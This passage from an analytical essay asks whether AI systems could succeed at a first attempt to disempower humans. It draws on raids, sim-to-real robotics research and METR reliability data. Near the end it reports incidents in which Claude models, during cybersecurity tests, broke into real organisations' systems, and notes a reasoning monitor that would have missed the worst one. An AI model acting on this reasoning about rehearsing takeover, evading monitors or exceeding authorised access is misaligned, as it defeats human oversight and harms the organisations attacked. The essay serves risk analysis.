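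The comparison with raids is least useful if there is no decisive moment. Carlsmith distinguishes four ways AIs could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning roughly that they could disempower all humans if they tried. The last column of this table applies his distinction to the AIs' own first attempt.

| Who could disempower people | What would have to happen | A single first attempt? |
|---|---|---|
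| One AI | It tries | Yes |
| Several AIs that can coordinate | They agree to try and act together | Yes, a joint one |
| Many AIs within a short period | They seek power separately at about the same time | No, though one AI's move might prompt the others |
| Many AIs over a long period | They seek power separately, and people fail to stop enough of them | No |

The argument about unrehearsed plans fits the first two rows best. In those cases, a group of AIs would also have to coordinate without people noticing, which is another step that could fail. Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no AI is ever strong enough to succeed alone. He expects that preventing a group from succeeding will be harder, because people will probably need some AIs to keep others in check.

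In the scenario in the last row, people would have time to notice and correct each AI, and Carlsmith considers this danger easier to prevent than the short-term version. They would probably see many failures, but each would be small and none would be as obvious as a failed raid. People could still lose control through the faults they missed, even if they fixed every one they found.

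## Whether AI systems can rehearse in simulation

An AI that cannot practise against real people without alerting them might practise in a simulation instead. It could run a plan thousands of times, observe every detail and lose nothing when the plan failed. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), a review of research on robots, lists the same advantages for training robots in simulation. No raiding force has had a mock-up with all three advantages. But practice in a simulation is useful only if what works there also works outside it.

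Robot engineers have long dealt with this problem. Real robots are slow to train and can break when they fall, so engineers use a simulator to train a policy, the rule that turns what a robot senses into its next movement. They then load the policy onto the real robot, where it often performs worse. This loss of performance, called the sim-to-real gap, occurs because the policy has adapted to the simulator's errors. For example, the simulated floor may be slightly too rough, the motors may respond too quickly, or the camera images may be too clean.

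### Many versions instead of one replica

The main remedy is domain randomisation. Engineers train the policy in many randomly varied simulations, instead of making one as accurate as possible, and hope that the real world will fall within the range. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) describes two kinds. Visual randomisation changes things like lighting and backgrounds, while dynamics randomisation changes physical properties such as mass and friction.

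When an AI system practises on a single simulated replica, engineers look for the policy that scores highest in it. A policy can score well there through a trick that works only because the replica is wrong. With randomisation, engineers look for the policy with the highest average score over many simulated worlds drawn from a chosen range. The trick fails in most of these worlds, so the average favours policies that do not need it.

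Raiders usually have time to build only one or two replicas. Howard's company in 1944 got some variety by having every platoon learn every other platoon's task, but the Abbottabad raiders always practised beside a chain-link fence, although the real compound had a solid wall. A simulator could easily replace the fence with a wall, but it would reveal the danger to the helicopters only if it also calculated how rotor downwash rebounds from a solid surface.

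Someone also has to choose which features of the simulation vary and by how much. Suppose ten features matter, and the range chosen for each has a 95 per cent chance of containing the real value, independently of the others. The chance that all ten ranges do so is only about 60 per cent, as with a raid of ten steps. With fifty features it is about 8 per cent. A real value slightly outside its range may do no harm, but the system gets no practice with variation in a feature that nobody thought to vary. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* describes four-legged robots for which randomising the physics was not enough. The engineers first had to model the motors better, and then randomised only what remained uncertain.

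Engineers can also correct a simulator with real-world measurements, for instance by adjusting the ranges until simulated movements match real ones. *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation* (2026) reports that policies trained this way tend to do better than those trained with fixed ranges. Failures are especially useful. *Fail2Progress* (2025) used a robot's failures to choose its further training and reached an average success rate of 86 per cent, against 48 per cent for randomisation alone. All of these methods require real attempts, and nobody has ever attempted the most dangerous parts of a plan to overpower humanity.

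Theory cannot yet fill that gap. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies* (2026) notes that the known mathematical limits on the sim-to-real gap under randomisation assume a finite set of possible actions. Most robots can push or turn by any amount, so these limits do not cover them.

### Three robots outside the simulator

Three recent studies tried policies on real robots without any further training, which researchers call zero-shot transfer.

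*DiffuDepGrasp* (2025) trained a policy to pick up objects with a robot arm, and modelled the errors that a depth camera makes. The real arm succeeded in 97.5 per cent of trials, with 20 trials for each category of object. Two simpler policies had performed reasonably in simulation but never succeeded on the real arm. One had trained with random noise, which presumably did not resemble the camera's real errors. A third policy's success rate fell from 91.3 per cent in simulation to 46.3 per cent in reality.

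*Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026) describes a walking robot. With a policy trained only on flat ground, without any variation, the robot did well in one test, but on an incline it fell in nine of ten trials, within a couple of seconds of starting to climb. With a policy trained on varied friction, it fell in some trials and succeeded in others, so practice with one hazard seems to have given some protection against a different one. The researchers then trained a policy on slopes of up to 20 degrees, which helped the robot cross uneven ground.

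The results in *AffordSim* (2026) were weaker. The robot had to pick up a banana and put it on a plate, with ten real trials for each version of the training. The best policy succeeded in one trial when the banana's position had not varied in simulation. It succeeded in three, four and five trials when the position had varied over ranges of 10, 15 and 20 centimetres, and in four when the range was 30 centimetres. The drop from five to four may mean that extra variety eventually stops helping, but it is a difference of only one trial. The wider ranges also came with more training examples, which could explain part of the earlier improvement.

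Tasks that need precise contact remain difficult. The policies in *ARSTAG* (2026) learned from simulated demonstrations, and the best picked up a brick in 92.5 per cent of real trials. The researchers still had trouble getting the robot to stack small blocks or insert a screw, possibly because both require very close alignment.

None of these is quite a first attempt in the way a raid is. The policies had no practice on the real robots, but engineers can try several methods on the hardware and keep the one that works. An AI with a single chance to carry out a secret plan could not test its methods this way to learn which would fail completely.

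### What an AI could and could not simulate

A simulation of chess is as good as the real game because the rules define the game completely. Software comes close, since a copy of a program behaves like the original if it runs on the same system with the same data. But real software work includes surprises that tidy practice tasks leave out. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) applied randomised training to AI agents that use software tools, varying problems that arise in such work, such as garbled text, temporary errors and irrelevant tools.

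AI developers already rely heavily on practice in domains where a computer can check the answers, such as coding and mathematics. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, attributes the gains in both to reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. The method is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to appear, as in choosing a new direction for research.

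People are much harder to simulate than software. An AI could have language models play the officials, soldiers and engineers who would oppose it, and vary their temperaments between runs. But nobody has a list of what makes a minister believe a warning, whereas engineers know that floors have friction and roughly how much. Some of the raids depended on such judgments. Maduro reportedly refused to cancel his soldiers' Christmas leave, and Amin's officers stayed out of sight because they suspected a coup. A good simulation might have included these decisions among the possibilities without showing that they would happen.

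The errors in such a simulation would also tend to be correlated. If one model plays every part, its errors in predicting how people behave in a crisis will affect every character and recur in every run.

Researchers can test simulated people against real survey answers or real choices in experiments. An AI that talked to many people every day would have plenty of material for such tests and might become good at predicting ordinary behaviour, which could be enough for the parts of a plan that depend on everyone acting as usual. But there is no record of how governments, armies and companies behave once they know an AI has turned against them, so there is nothing to check that part of the simulation against. Those institutions would also change their procedures after the first move.

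### Success on one try and on every try

An AI that could not rehearse a plan would have to rely on general skill, as the Americans who rescued the airman from Iran seem to have done. The best-known measure of that skill is in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It ranks tasks by how long they take a human expert. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time, and its 80 per cent horizon is the length at which METR predicts it will succeed four times in five. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

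Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's time horizons as of October 2026. The highest were for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April: about 17.4 hours at 50 per cent success (range 8.5 to 55.1) and 3.1 hours at 80 per cent (range 1.6 to 6.7). METR warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable because it has few tasks that long. It updated its tests in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that newer models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

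If a plan required twenty tasks in a row, each with an 80 per cent chance of success and no way to recover from failure, it would work about once in 87 attempts. A plan with only one attempt therefore needs steps that are much more reliable than that. METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring it would take many more tasks, and very short ones. Its method gives a rough idea, though. It fits a curve of the form

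*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*),

where *P* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon and *b* sets how steeply the chance falls. The two figures for Mythos Preview imply that *b* is about 0.8, and the curve then reaches 99 per cent at about three and a half minutes.

That number is only an illustration. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons with a more flexible curve and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. The real 99 per cent horizon could therefore be quite different. According to *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), even the published horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 if the estimates of human working time are off, although the rate of improvement hardly changes.

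An average success rate of 50 per cent can also come from two very different patterns. METR runs each task six times. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The table compares this pattern with one in which the agent has even odds on every task. It assumes that the agent has even odds on each of the mixed tasks.

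| Pattern | Success on one try | Success on all six tries | At least one success in six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task has even odds | 50% | 2% | 98% |
| A third always work, a third never do, a third have even odds | 50% | 34% | 66% |

The second pattern is better for an AI that gets only one try. If it knew which tasks it could always do, it could build a plan from those and be far more reliable than its average success rate suggests. It might learn which tasks these are by practicing in simulation, at least in domains that can be simulated well. But repeated tries would help little with the tasks it always fails.

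METR's tasks are also more forgiving than a raid, because an agent can test its work and fix failures within a single run, before handing in the result. METR describes the typical long task as debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals new problems. The commandos at Entebbe could not have repeated their approach to the sentry.

Agents are less reliable at work that nobody designed as a test. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates for the jobs its researchers delegate. In October 2026, agents working without human intervention finished 46 per cent of the jobs that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For jobs of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Part of the rise may have come from researchers learning what to delegate. The rate also depends heavily on the type of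 work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding jobs for inference (running a trained model).

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such company data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. Faisal reports that Naam calculated an 80 per cent horizon for real work of about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Critics have objected that some of the jobs may have been impossible. If more than a fifth of the jobs of every length were impossible, even a perfect agent would have no 80 per cent horizon.

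AI models show a similar weakness in work that depends on judgement. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six current models on tasks from its own work, and that none met its standard for employees. METR asked models to design new tests of AI for its staff to use, and the staff found none of the tests useful. Faisal adds that METR rated the best model at this task, Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

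A large plan against people would involve a lot of work with vague goals and nobody to check the result. Current figures therefore suggest that such a plan would usually fail on the first attempt. This may not hold for long, because the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, as measured by METR, has been doubling about every four months.

### When the simulation was real

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests. Their instructions stated that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet.

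The incidents are evidence against the premise that untried actions fail. The models had presumably never practised against these organisations, yet they gained access. Computer networks can be simulated well because a practice network can run the same software as a real one. In effect, the models used skills from simulated exercises in the real world without anyone intending it.

People did not notice the incidents at once, either. Anthropic found the first three in a review it began on 23 July, although the earliest dated from April. The review covered about 141,000 test runs but missed some others with internet access. Among those was a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic did not find until August or later. In October the company disclosed further cases in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which it had also noticed only later.

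The models in the four incidents did not try to hide what they were doing. The records existed, but nobody had looked at the right ones. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. It reports that its new live monitors reliably catch this behaviour. But a separate monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the worst incident, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated.

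Anthropic's own rehearsals also had a sim-to-real gap. Its tests before release did not reveal behaviour this serious, partly because they had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real. The company later built one. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the worst incident, was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models about 30 per cent. But in Anthropic's simulated version of that incident, the newer models did harm only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the results mean for the real internet.

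A misaligned AI waiting for a real opportunity would have to tell it from a test, and a mistake could expose the AI. One of the four models spent a long time checking whether the internet it had reached was real, and wrongly concluded that it was in a replica of the entire internet. It later realised its error and stopped the attack. When Anthropic reran the model from earlier points, it usually carried on with the attack. Anthropic thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task, so the mistake may not show how well a model could tell the difference if it were trying to.

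The incidents are a poor guide to how often such actions succeed. Models got into real systems in seven test runs, but to calculate a success rate we would also need to know in how many runs they tried and failed. A list of famous raids has the same problem, because it doesn't give the number of failed attempts.

The incidents reveal even less about large plans. In each run, a single model worked on its assigned task for between 10 and 34 hours, with no sign of wider goals or coordination with other models. Breaking into a computer system might be one step in a plan to take power, and it is probably one of the easiest to practise. The models also did not have to keep what they had gained while people tried to take it back. After discovering the incidents, Anthropic added monitoring, secured its test environments and set new requirements for outside testers. An AI trying to take power would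 have to overcome that kind of response while still carrying out its plan.
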